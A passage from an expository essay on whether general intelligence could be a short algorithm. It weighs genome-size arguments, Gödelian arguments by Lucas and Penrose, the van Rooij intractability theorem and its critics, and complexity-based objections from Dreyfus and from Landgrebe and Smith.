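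Some supporters of the compact-algorithm view go further. In *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning*, Franz (2015) puts the genome at 715 megabytes (of 1,048,576 bytes each). He notes that it would fit on a compact disc and is much smaller than Microsoft Office, and concludes that the algorithm for general intelligence "must be simple compared to modern software".

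But 750 megabytes would still be a large program, with almost 19 million lines at 40 characters each, nearly half the 40 million that Kassan gave for Windows. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, so the true figure is lower, but nobody knows by how much. The calculation proves that the instructions for building a newborn brain are far shorter than a list of its connections. Their length could still fall anywhere in a very wide range, and people could write them out only if they were near the short end.

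Zador uses the same arithmetic to argue against a clever general-purpose learning algorithm. Engineers used more than 10 million labelled examples to train one system that answers questions about pictures. To get as many, a child would have to ask one question roughly every three seconds, day and night, for a year. Many animals have far less time to learn. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Different species of deer mice dig different burrows, and young mice raised by another species still dig like their biological parents. Zador concludes that evolution has already done much of the learning and that the genome stores a compressed version of the result.

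If he is right, a short genome could still hold thousands of small rules for particular tasks and no master learning rule. The genome's size limits how much it can contain, but not how the contents are organised. However, his best examples are instincts, and people are not born with a tendency to do algebra. He also concedes that humans spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal.

### Compressing a network through a small genome

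Zador and his colleagues tested whether a small set of rules can specify a network that works without training (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used two artificial networks. The larger one represented the brain and did a task such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one represented the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of binary digits, and the small network took the labels of two neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them.

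The researchers briefly trained the large network on its task, then trained the small one to approximate the resulting weights. They replaced the large network's weights with this approximation and began again, repeating the cycle 500 times for the digits. The small network had too few weights to memorise the large one, so it had to capture regularities in the wiring.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Performance before any further training |
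|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% for a fully trained network) |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% for a fully trained network) |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3.3 million | about 3,500-fold | nearly as good as a trained network |
| Running by a simulated cheetah | not given here | 4.9-fold | close to a trained network |

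Guessing would score 10% on the digits and the photographs. When the researchers shuffled the weights for the digits, the score fell to that level, so the small network had captured where each weight belonged as well as the overall mix of strong and weak ones. Networks trained from scratch often made the cheetah move in odd ways, such as sliding on its chin, but the compressed ones made it run normally.

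Compression did not always help. The digit network's inherited weights slightly slowed learning to recognise clothes. With photographs, the compressed networks started from a higher score but learned no faster than networks with random weights. When the team moved from photographs to house numbers, the compressed weights were as useful as the full set, although the small network held 92 times fewer numbers. Shuvaev and colleagues stress that their training method isn't a realistic model of evolution. It passes what a network learned in its "lifetime" directly into the genome, which animals can't do.

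These figures are far below 600,000-fold. The researchers point out that their method could compress larger networks much more, because the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. Ten billion neurons would need labels of just 34 bits. However, a genome of the minimum size might not specify a brain that works well. How far a network compresses also depends on what it does. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), connections trained directly on a memory-matching task were consistently harder to compress than those trained on a simpler task about odd and even numbers. Nobody has measured how well the wiring for something like scientific reasoning would compress.

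### What the genome leaves out

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. A few lines of code can print π only because the computer already has circuits and software that do arithmetic. The genome needs a living cell, which already contains the molecules that copy DNA and build proteins, and those proteins fold into shape through the laws of chemistry, without further instructions. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika recount how John von Neumann described in 1951 that an organism that reproduces needs both instructions for building itself and a machine to carry them out.

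This probably adds less to the length than it first appears, since the genome includes recipes for most of the cell's machinery and the relevant laws of physics take little space to write down. But running the genome as a program would require either simulating the chemistry of a growing embryo, which is hopelessly slow, or finding a shortcut. Reading the genome also wouldn't reveal the brain's learning rule in any obvious way. A reader of Byrnes suggested that genes often encode the "boundaries" of the brain's algorithm, because they control how structures grow and don't carry out the thinking. *Complex computation from developmental priors* still describes it as a mystery how development turns a genome into circuits for particular tasks.

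A genome's size is also a poor guide to what it contains. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, as Zador mentions, but nobody takes this as evidence that the lungfish has a more complex mind.

Experience adds information that is not in the genome. The senses would have to deliver about 160,000 useful bits per second, day and night, to supply one bit for each of 100 trillion synapses by the age of 20. That is roughly the data rate of streamed music. This calculation doesn't show how much the brain keeps, but it suggests that experience could supply far more information than the genome does. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) predicts that animals whose genomes are small relative to their nervous systems should depend more on learning after birth.

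The genome argument can't show that an adult mind has a short description, but the compact-algorithm view requires only that the learning rule be short. Anyone who built just that rule would still have to give the system experience comparable to a childhood.

### Chimpanzees, farmers and physicists

The evolutionary argument is meant to narrow the estimate by counting only the genetic difference between people and their nearest relatives. Franz borrows a 2008 calculation by Berglas. About 1.5% of human DNA encodes genes, perhaps 10% of that has to do with intelligence, and the genes of humans and chimpanzees differ by about 1%. Multiplying 715 megabytes by all three percentages gives 11 kilobytes. Franz allows that this could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, but hardly more.

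The estimate could easily be wrong by more. The 10% is a guess, and the calculation omits all the DNA outside genes, where Berglas put the difference at 5%. Much of that DNA may do nothing, but some of it controls when and where genes switch on, which matters a great deal for brain development. If a tenth of those differences affected intelligence, they would add about 3.5 megabytes, more than 300 times Berglas's total.

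A more basic problem is that the 11 kilobytes measure a change to something that already exists. A tiny software update can add an impressive feature, but it is useless without the program it updates. The small difference means that getting from a chimpanzee to a human took few changes, but it doesn't measure how much information the two share, and most of what a human brain needs may be in the shared part.

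In his essay for the Oxford Martin School, Deutsch nevertheless uses the same comparison to argue that AGI research could plausibly be missing "just a single idea". He reasons that people can create new explanations and apes can't, so the information for this ability must lie in the relatively few differences between their DNA. He considers learning from experience and reward a hopeless approach, and he expects the missing idea to come from philosophy, specifically from Karl Popper's theory that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism.

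Deutsch's argument depends on a sharp difference in kind between humans and apes. If the difference is mostly one of degree, the DNA evidence has another explanation. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and a few genetic changes that made the same tissue grow for longer might account for much of the difference between the species. In that case, there would be no single new idea to find in the genetic differences, and the important principles would be much older. Comparing genomes can't show which explanation is right.

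Zador takes the second view. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, while the basic organisation of the neocortex is about 100 million years old, and he knows of no fundamental principle in human brains that mouse brains lack. Language and reasoning may therefore be relatively easy to add, but only once that foundation is in place. In 2019, he thought AI was further from a mouse than a mouse is from a person.

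The range of skills people can learn is a good reason to think that human brains contain some widely useful way of learning. Farming is roughly 10,000 years old and modern physics only a few hundred, so evolution has not had time to build a special brain circuit for quantum mechanics. Physicists must be using abilities that evolved for other purposes, which counts against the idea that every skill needs its own inherited program.

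The human ability to learn physics is weaker evidence that there is only one such procedure. A person might do so by combining older systems for language, space, number and imitation. Physicists also rely on books, notation and centuries of other people's work. Humans who lived before farming had much the same brains and no physics, so a large part of the ability came from outside the brain. Zador also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, by which every learning method does badly on some kinds of data. The brain's method therefore can't be good at everything, though it may be well suited to the sort of world people live in.

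### The search for a short program

Even if Berglas's figure were exactly right and we lacked only 11 kilobytes of code, question 2, whether people could find the right program with feasible effort, would still be open. There are about 2⁹⁰⁰⁰⁰ programs of that length, a number with some 27,000 digits. Franz expects a good method to use the data to choose where to expand its search, rather than try every program.

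A short, general program can still be useless in practice. Franz describes Levin search, which runs every possible program, starting with the shortest, until one produces the required output. The method takes only a few lines to state and will eventually find such a program if one exists, but it is far too slow for almost any practical purpose. AGI researchers need a procedure that is also fast on the problems people face, and neither the size of the genome nor the laws of physics shows that such a procedure is easy to find.

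Evolution did find one, but by Zador's estimate it drew on the life experiences of quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Engineers have advantages that evolution lacked. They can calculate which way to adjust a weight instead of waiting for a lucky mutation, and they can quickly copy a useful part from one design into another. They can also examine a finished brain, which helps much more if the cortex repeats one basic design than if every area works differently.

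## Mathematical arguments against an algorithmic mind

Evidence from physics and genetics can only make a claim about the brain more or less likely, but some critics of the algorithmic view think they can prove it false with mathematics. Some use the limits of formal logic to argue that no computer could do everything a mathematician does, so they answer no to question 1. Others accept that the mind is a computation but argue that nobody could find the program by training a machine on examples, so they answer no to question 2. Both groups start from theorems that few people dispute, so most of the debate is about the premises that connect those theorems to people.

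### A sentence that a system cannot prove

A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements, so a machine can check whether a proof follows the rules. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved his first incompleteness theorem, which states that every consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic has some arithmetical statements it can neither prove nor disprove.

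Gödel built such a statement, and he began by turning formulas into numbers. Suppose the symbol 0 has code 1 and the equals sign has code 2. The formula "0 = 0" then has the codes 1, 2, 1. We can combine these into one number by using them as powers of the first three primes, which gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it gets a number in a similar way. Checking whether proof number p proves formula number m is then a long calculation with p and m, and a system that can do arithmetic can carry it out.

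The next step makes a formula refer to itself. Some formulas have a blank for a number, as "x is even" does. Consider this one:

*No number codes a proof of what you get by writing x in the blank of formula number x.*

This formula also has a number, which we can call f. Writing f in the formula's blank gives a sentence we can call G. G means that the system has no proof of the sentence you get by writing f in the blank of formula number f. That sentence is G itself, so G amounts to "this system cannot prove G".

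Now suppose the system does prove G. Some number codes the proof, and the system can confirm this by calculation, so it can also prove that G has a proof, which is the denial of G. A consistent system therefore can't prove G. Since that is exactly what G states, G is true. (In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser refined the construction to give a sentence that no consistent system can prove or disprove.)

### How Lucas and Penrose use it

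J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, used the theorem to argue against mechanism, the view that we can explain minds as machines. He treats a machine as a formal system in physical form, since its fixed rules determine everything it could produce as true. Suppose someone proposes a particular machine as a model of Lucas's mind. If it is consistent and can do arithmetic, there is a sentence G that it can't prove. Lucas has followed Gödel's reasoning and can see that G is true, so he is not that machine. The mechanist can add G as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine has a new sentence that it can't prove, and Lucas can repeat the argument.

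*The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that the argument, if it works, would refute both the theory that the mind is a computer and the view that a machine could, even in principle, have all our cognitive abilities.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). His later version relies on Turing's result about halting. In a retrospect on *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) also described this result as easier to prove and more directly about machines. Let A be a procedure that takes two numbers, q and n, and tries to establish that program q never stops on input n. If A stops, it has concluded that q runs for ever on n. We assume that A is sound, meaning that this conclusion is never wrong.

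Suppose A is given the same number twice. A(n, n) depends only on n, so it is one of the programs on the list, say program k running on input n. When n = k, A(k, k) is the same computation as program k on input k. If it stopped, A would have wrongly determined that it never stops. So it never stops. We have just worked this out, even though A can't determine it. Penrose concludes that mathematicians don't find truths by any procedure that they could know to be sound.

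### What the mathematician has to know

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the main objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper, in reply to an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. The reasoning about G assumes that the machine is consistent, so it establishes only that if the machine is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this conditional too. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, it can't prove that it is consistent, so Lucas can do better than the machine only if he knows that it is.

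Most mathematicians are confident that small systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, are consistent. But the machine in Lucas's argument is supposed to produce everything he would ever accept as mathematically true, and no one has shown that he or anyone else could tell whether it is consistent. Good logicians have been wrong about much simpler systems. In 1932 Alonzo Church, of the Church–Turing thesis, published a system of logic that his students Stephen Kleene and Rosser proved inconsistent three years later.

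Penrose replies that mathematicians can correct their mistakes, so his argument concerns only the truths they would finally regard as unassailable. But a machine can correct its mistakes too. If it can take back earlier answers, the list of everything it has ever asserted is no longer a consistent formal system, and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to that list. Turing similarly said in 1947 that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

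In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf concluded that Lucas's argument shows at most that if a person is a Turing machine, they can't find out which one. This would limit self-knowledge, but it is no evidence that the person is not a machine.

In his review of Penrose's 1994 book, Putnam added that every rule mathematicians rely on might be obvious to them even if the program that generates all those rules is too long and complicated for anyone to check. GPT-3 illustrates the difficulty, since its weights completely specify a program, but nobody could read through them and certify that it never contradicts itself. Penrose's argument is therefore strongest against someone who expects to write down the whole procedure of mathematical thought and see that it is sound. Supporters of the compact-algorithm view expect to write down only a learning rule, and a person can fully understand a learning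 rule without knowing whether everything learned with it is true.

Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, objected to the argument's picture of mathematicians as deriving the consequences of fixed axioms. Mathematicians use trial and error, insight and inspiration, even if logicians can later put the finished proofs into a formal system. This gives Penrose only limited support, because a computer can also work by trial and error.

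*Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument, which most readers had ignored but which *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) considers more interesting than the first. I suppose that I am some formal system F, without needing to inspect my program. Because I trust my own mathematical reasoning, I then trust F, and I also trust the larger system F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. But if I am F, then F′ already contains everything I can work out from that supposition, and F′ can't prove its own Gödel sentence. The supposition leads to a contradiction, so I am not F, whatever F may be.

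The weak point in Penrose's argument is the assumption that we can be certain our own reasoning is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a machine that proves its own consistency is inconsistent. This assumption therefore conflicts with the claim "I am a machine" even without F′. Penrose rejects the claim, but one could just as reasonably reject the assumption.

Both arguments also concern an ideal mathematician. A real mathematician writes a finite number of statements in a lifetime, and any finite list is computable because a program can contain it. To show that no machine could do what a mathematician does, Lucas and Penrose must imagine a mathematician who never tires, dies or makes a lasting mistake, and nobody can observe what such a person would prove.

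*Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), a reply to Lucas in the same journal, compared his argument to "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence" illustrates the trick. Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true. Everyone else can consistently assert it, but nobody concludes from this that they have a mental power Lucas lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a wide consensus that arguments of this kind against mechanism fail, although philosophers disagree about exactly where they go wrong.

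In a 1951 lecture, Gödel himself drew the more careful conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even in pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human mind could ever solve. He believed the first, because he shared David Hilbert's faith that people can eventually answer every well-posed mathematical question, but he didn't claim to have proved it. Someone who thinks the brain runs an algorithm can readily accept the second possibility, since it would hardly be surprising if some mathematics were beyond us.

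### Penrose's appeal to quantum physics

If Penrose is right, something in the brain does what no Turing machine can. Ordinary quantum effects wouldn't explain this, because a quantum computer can compute only the functions that a Turing machine can. He therefore proposed a change to physics.

In quantum mechanics a particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several states at once. When someone measures it, only one state remains, apparently at random. Randomness wouldn't help anyone to see mathematical truths, so Penrose suggested that superpositions also collapse by themselves, because of gravity, after a time of roughly

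τ ≈ ħ / E

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and E is the gravitational energy associated with the difference between the alternatives. A superposition on the scale of an atom would last about 10 million years, and one involving an isolated kilogram about 10⁻³⁷ seconds. For collapse to take a fortieth of a second, a plausible timescale for events in the brain, E would have to be about 4 × 10⁻³³ joules. Penrose adds that the outcome of collapse is neither random nor computable. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that it happens in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

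Penrose and Hameroff's model can explain mathematical insight only if gravity causes quantum superpositions to collapse and the outcome follows a law that no Turing machine can compute. The superpositions must also survive in warm, crowded cells long enough for gravity to end them, and the collapses must affect which neurons fire in a way that leads mathematicians towards the truth. Nobody has established that all of this happens. When the philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked the model, Penrose and Hameroff called their arguments highly misleading and in some respects factually wrong.

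Steven Byrnes expected the gap between quantum mechanics and gravity to have no bearing on brains, whereas Penrose considers it central to human thought. Penrose's main reason for expecting uncomputable physics in neurons is the argument from Gödel, so if that argument fails, there is little reason left to look for it.

### Parts of mathematics that computability leaves out

In *Minding the gap between artificial and biological computing paradigms*, Kirkpatrick (2026) also argues from incompleteness, but without appealing to new physics. Turing designed his machine to copy how a person calculates, but mathematicians also notice mistakes, invent methods, and leave one logical system to set up another. Kirkpatrick, a mathematician at the University of Illinois, thinks AI research has been circular because mathematicians reduced human ingenuity to a few parts, engineers built machines to copy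 those parts, and some engineers then claimed to have reproduced the ingenuity.

The historical point is fair, and it agrees with the narrow reading of the Church–Turing thesis. But it doesn't show that thinking is more than calculation, because simple steps can add up to activities that look nothing like rote, as when a list of multiplications produces a translation from French.

Kirkpatrick's stronger claim is that people can prove theorems that computers never can. The example is Kruskal's tree theorem. In its simplest form, it concerns trees in the mathematical sense, which are branching diagrams without loops, and it implies that in any infinite sequence of finite trees, some earlier tree fits inside a later one. According to Kirkpatrick, computers use a logic called second-order arithmetic, which is too weak to prove the theorem, whereas mathematicians can move to set theory and prove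 it there. (The best-known result of this kind, by the logician Harvey Friedman, concerns a weaker system than full second-order arithmetic.)

The bigger problem is the premise that computers are confined to one logic. A computer manipulates symbols by whatever rules its program contains, and these can be the rules of set theory. A program that lists every possible proof in set theory, shortest first, and checks each one would eventually reach a proof of Kruskal's theorem without copying it from anyone. Kirkpatrick accepts that computers can check such proofs, which is the only ability this program needs. It would be hopelessly slow, but that is a problem of tractability, and the claim was about what computers can never do.

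Kirkpatrick could answer that a person had to choose set theory. The question would then be whether a program could choose good new axioms, which the incompleteness theorem doesn't address. In 1939, Turing explored one way of extending a system, which was to add the statement that the system is consistent, do the same to the enlarged system, and continue without end. He showed that this can settle every true statement of one simple form, and conjectured that it would do the same for a larger class. A proof published in 1962 refuted the conjecture, and Kirkpatrick takes this to mean that the mathematical objection to machine intelligence is still viable. But the refutation would count against machines only if mathematicians could settle the statements that Turing's method misses, and nobody has shown that they can.

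The same gap appears in Kirkpatrick's claim that programmers can judge more reliably than software whether a program will stop. Turing proved that no program gets every case right, but people don't get every case right either. A student could write a program that looks for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stops if it finds one. Until mathematicians proved the theorem, nobody knew for certain that the program would run for ever.

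### The Ingenia theorem

Unlike Lucas, the cognitive scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) grant in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that human cognition is a computation and that some program behaves as people do. But they claim that nobody could find that program by machine learning, because the task is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works in ideal conditions. Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution D, which is a source of pairs, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way. The standard is very low:

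chance of a human-like response ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. Random guessing scores the size of Bₛ divided by the size of B. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n, the length of the situation's description in bits, grows, but no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show 10 of them in the situation, guessing scores 1%. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², the program has to score only 1.01%. Ingenia's method may fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too fast either.

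The proof is a reduction, which shows that one problem is at least as hard as another. The known hard problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is a single bit. We must decide whether some short, fast program always predicts y from x, or whether no program of that length predicts y noticeably better than a coin toss. We are promised that one of the two is true.

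Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is NP-hard, although it sounds easy. A fast method for it would therefore give fast methods for a huge family of problems whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Suppose Ingenia did have a fast learning method. We could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

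1. Give the method the samples, with each x as a "situation" and each y as a "behaviour".
2. Test the program it produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats a coin toss, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

If a perfect program exists, at least one of the method's attempts will very probably produce a program that beats a coin toss. If no program beats chance, nothing the method produces can pass the test. Either way, we quickly get an answer that is almost always right. Since Perfect-vs-Chance has no fast solution, Ingenia can't have a fast method.

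Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call such systems "decoys", which go wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive they look. They argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because a fast way to build the pieces and put them together would be a fast way to build the whole.

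### Which data the proof covers

In the description of Ingenia's task, D is a source of human behaviour, but in the reduction it can be any source of data that a fast program could generate. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, argues that this difference invalidates the proof. A method might learn human behaviour well but fail completely on the artificial data of Perfect-vs-Chance, and then the recipe above wouldn't work. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition".

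To show the problem with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition. Every step of the proof stays the same. The proof would then show that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, although a neural network learned to do it successfully in 2012. The same reasoning would prove that a machine can't learn to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

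The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could generate. Computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s. A good cipher, for example, is easy to run, but its output looks random to anyone without the key. To get a result about people, someone would have to show that human behaviour is hard to learn in the same way. Human behaviour seems to have a lot of structure that makes it easier to learn. A chess player's moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess, which excludes most of the patterns that D could contain in the proof.

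According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it important that the proof allows only data that a fast program can generate, not completely arbitrary data. Guerzhoy answers that this restriction still allows endless data that no person would produce, including gibberish.

A more promising defence is that people with pencil and paper can follow any algorithm, ciphers included, so human behaviour must contain some unlearnable patterns. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use paper, their intermediate steps are part of their behaviour, and including these in the data may make the learning problem easy. If the data leave out both the steps and the secret key, no machine can learn to predict the coded message, but no human onlooker could predict it either, so this failure wouldn't make the machine less than human.

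Learning systems also differ in their inductive bias, their built-in tendency to learn some patterns over others. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet detect the same small features in every part of an image, which suits photographs. Neerlandistiek (2024), reporting on a talk by van Rooij, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Choosing good assumptions of that kind is a large part of a machine-learning engineer's work.

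Existing systems also provide some evidence. A language model that predicts the next word of a text written by a person chooses from tens of thousands of words, and it is right far more often than random guessing would be. This doesn't refute the theorem, because next-word prediction is a narrow kind of behaviour and the theorem concerns how the required computation grows as situations get longer. But van Rooij and colleagues also write that the systems people build in practice fail to meet even the theorem's low standard, which is wrong for next-word prediction.

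Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human behaviour is tractable to learn, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Anyone who says that larger models are bound to reach AGI still needs an argument.

### Why evolution and childhood succeeded

Evolution and childhood together produce a program with human behaviour in every adult. The theorem therefore cannot rule out every process that produces such a program, and its defenders need to explain how evolution and childhood differ from the processes it does rule out.

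Evolution is not a counterexample to the theorem, because it did not have to match samples of human behaviour. It would have produced some kind of animal in any case, and "human-like" became a target only after humans existed. But this reasoning also shows how narrow the theorem is. Engineers who reward a system for solving problems aren't matching samples of human behaviour either, and a machine could do the full range of human intellectual work without acting like a person.

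Evolution could not have succeeded by blind search either. If each life tested one program, the quadrillions of animals in Zador's estimate would be enough to test every program of only a little over 50 bits, since 2⁵⁰ is roughly 10¹⁵. Evolution must have relied on structure in the problem, such as small improvements that made further improvements possible.

Childhood is more awkward for the theorem's defenders, because children learn partly from examples of what people do in different situations. A child who grows up among French speakers learns French in a few years, so French as people actually speak it is not one of the hard cases, at least for a learner that starts with a child's brain. Languages that children couldn't learn would die out with the generation that invented them, leaving only those that people can learn. The child's inherited bias may explain much of this success. The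 theorem doesn't rule out building a similar bias into a machine, but it doesn't show how to find one.

### What a proof can settle

A proof establishes what follows from its definitions and axioms, and some of these results apply to any future AGI. No machine that works as a consistent formal system can prove every truth of arithmetic, however intelligent it is. If the standard assumptions about NP-hard problems are right, no fast learning algorithm can handle every kind of data that a fast program can generate. That would rule out the most ambitious form of the compact-algorithm view, in which one short rule quickly learns anything with a simple pattern behind it. A short rule might still learn the kinds of things people actually encounter.

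Each argument adds a premise about people to reach a conclusion about human minds. Lucas and Penrose's argument requires that mathematicians can recognise the consistency of whatever system produces their beliefs, but mathematicians have accepted inconsistent systems without noticing. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument requires that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst artificial data, but children learn much of it. Kirkpatrick's argument requires that people extend their logic in a way that no program could. There is less evidence about that premise, and AI systems' performance in research mathematics is a better test of it than another theorem about incompleteness.

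## Arguments from complexity and from living systems

Lucas, Penrose and van Rooij argued from theorems. Other critics of the algorithmic view start from observations of skilled people, brains and living cells, and argue that no algorithm works in the same way. Some conclude that AGI is impossible, and others only that computer scientists are pursuing it the wrong way.

### Know-how that nobody can write down

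The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was one of the first serious critics of AI research. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus ridiculed such forecasts in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation that compared AI to alchemy. He explained his reasons at length in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

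Dreyfus's main distinction is between knowing that something is true and knowing how to do something. A learner driver may follow a rule such as "change up at ten miles an hour". An experienced driver hears the engine, feels the hill and changes gear without thinking about either. Dreyfus thought that the expert has stopped using the rule and simply responds to the situation, rather than following the rule faster and unconsciously.

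Common sense raises the same problem on a larger scale. A programmer who writes down the gear rule soon has to add an exception for steep hills, then an exception to that for icy ones, with no obvious place to stop. People don't need a list of exceptions because they already have a sense of what matters in the situation. Dreyfus believed that this sense comes from having a body, needs and a culture, and that nobody could turn it into a set of stated facts.

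Dreyfus's argument was a good one against the AI of his time, which consisted largely of hand-written rules. It is much less clear that it counts against systems that learn. If a neural network acquires know-how, then an algorithm can have know-how that no one could have written down. Dreyfus felt vindicated when researchers moved away from hand-written rules, and said in 2007, "I figure I won and it's over", but he had won only the argument about rules.

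A machine may also use other means to do what people do by know-how. Dreyfus lost a game to a chess program in the 1960s, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions per second, which no grandmaster does. Even if people don't do something by following rules, that is a poor reason to conclude that a rule-following machine can't do it, though Deep Blue is not evidence that rules and search can replace common sense.

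Dreyfus's objection extends to learning systems, because any set of examples fits many different generalisations and a network may learn one that no person would. If every cow in the training photographs is standing in a field, the network may learn to detect grass. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus argued that a network would generalise as we do only if it shared our sense of what is relevant, which would require something like our bodies and needs. But people mostly write about and photograph what matters to them, so a large enough collection of text and pictures contains a great deal of evidence about what people find relevant. Experiments would have to show how far a system can get on that evidence alone.

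### Can mathematics model a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, agree with Dreyfus's conclusion but want a firmer basis for it than the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, on which he had drawn. Jobst Landgrebe runs an AI company, and Barry Smith is a philosopher known for his work on how to organise scientific data. They have no quarrel with AI that does particular jobs, such as translation. Their claim is that nobody will ever build a machine with the general abilities of a crow, let alone a person. In simplified form, they argue as follows:

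1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer this is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, we need a mathematical model that predicts what it will do.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The brain and nervous system are a complex system.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that AGI is impossible. They accept that brains obey the laws of physics, but argue that we can't use those laws to calculate what a brain will do. They say this limit applies to any AI software anyone might invent, including neural networks.

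The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, where Landgrebe and Smith say that complex systems lack the properties that make a process easy to model statistically. One such property is that the next event depends only on the last one or two. In a conversation, what "yes" means may depend on something said an hour ago. Another is that averages preserve the information we need, but averaging a thousand conversations doesn't produce a conversation. Machine learning also works best when the training examples are a fair sample of the cases to come, and they argue that no such sample of human conversation exists because each conversation differs too much from those before it.

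The computer scientist William Rapaport taught at the same university as Smith, and Landgrebe and Smith thank him in their book for his comments. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith claim one kind of impossibility and give evidence for another. They say they mean mathematical impossibility, with the halting problem as their example, but they offer no proof like Turing's. They show in great detail that today's mathematical methods don't work on complex systems. Concluding that AGI is impossible also requires the premise that nobody will ever find other methods.

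Landgrebe and Smith reply that the necessary discovery would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and suggests that people could have said the same about physics before calculus. Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine, but the comparison is weak because a perpetual motion machine would break a well-tested physical law, and nobody has named a law that an AGI would break.

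Even the meaning of the fourth step is in some doubt. Landgrebe and Smith come close to defining a complex system as one that no model can reliably predict, which makes the claim that nobody can model such systems nearly true by definition. The fifth step then becomes the hard one, because it has to show that the brain is complex in this strong sense. Landgrebe and Smith cite a book by Stefan Thurner and colleagues for their account of complex systems, but Rapaport points out that Thurner and colleagues also write there that "complex systems are algorithmic".

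Rapaport's other objection is that the second and third steps set the standard too high. He distinguishes emulating something, which means reproducing its internal process, from simulating it, which only requires the same results. AI researchers mostly want the results. Human intelligence also covers a wide range, and an AGI only has to fall within that range, not copy a particular person. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable either, and Rapaport thinks the sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than people do.

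He adds that a perfect model might be a handicap. Every model leaves things out, and an animal that took in everything around it would have too much to process and would never act. People get by on partial models of a world that is itself a complex system, so it isn't obvious why a machine would need a complete one. (None of this makes Rapaport an enthusiast for language models. He thought in 2024 that they only appeared to understand language, and that an AGI would need other methods as well.)

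### An unpredictable system that is easy to build

A short equation shows how far apart predicting a system and building one can be. Take a number x between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply this rule:

next x = 4 × x × (1 − x)

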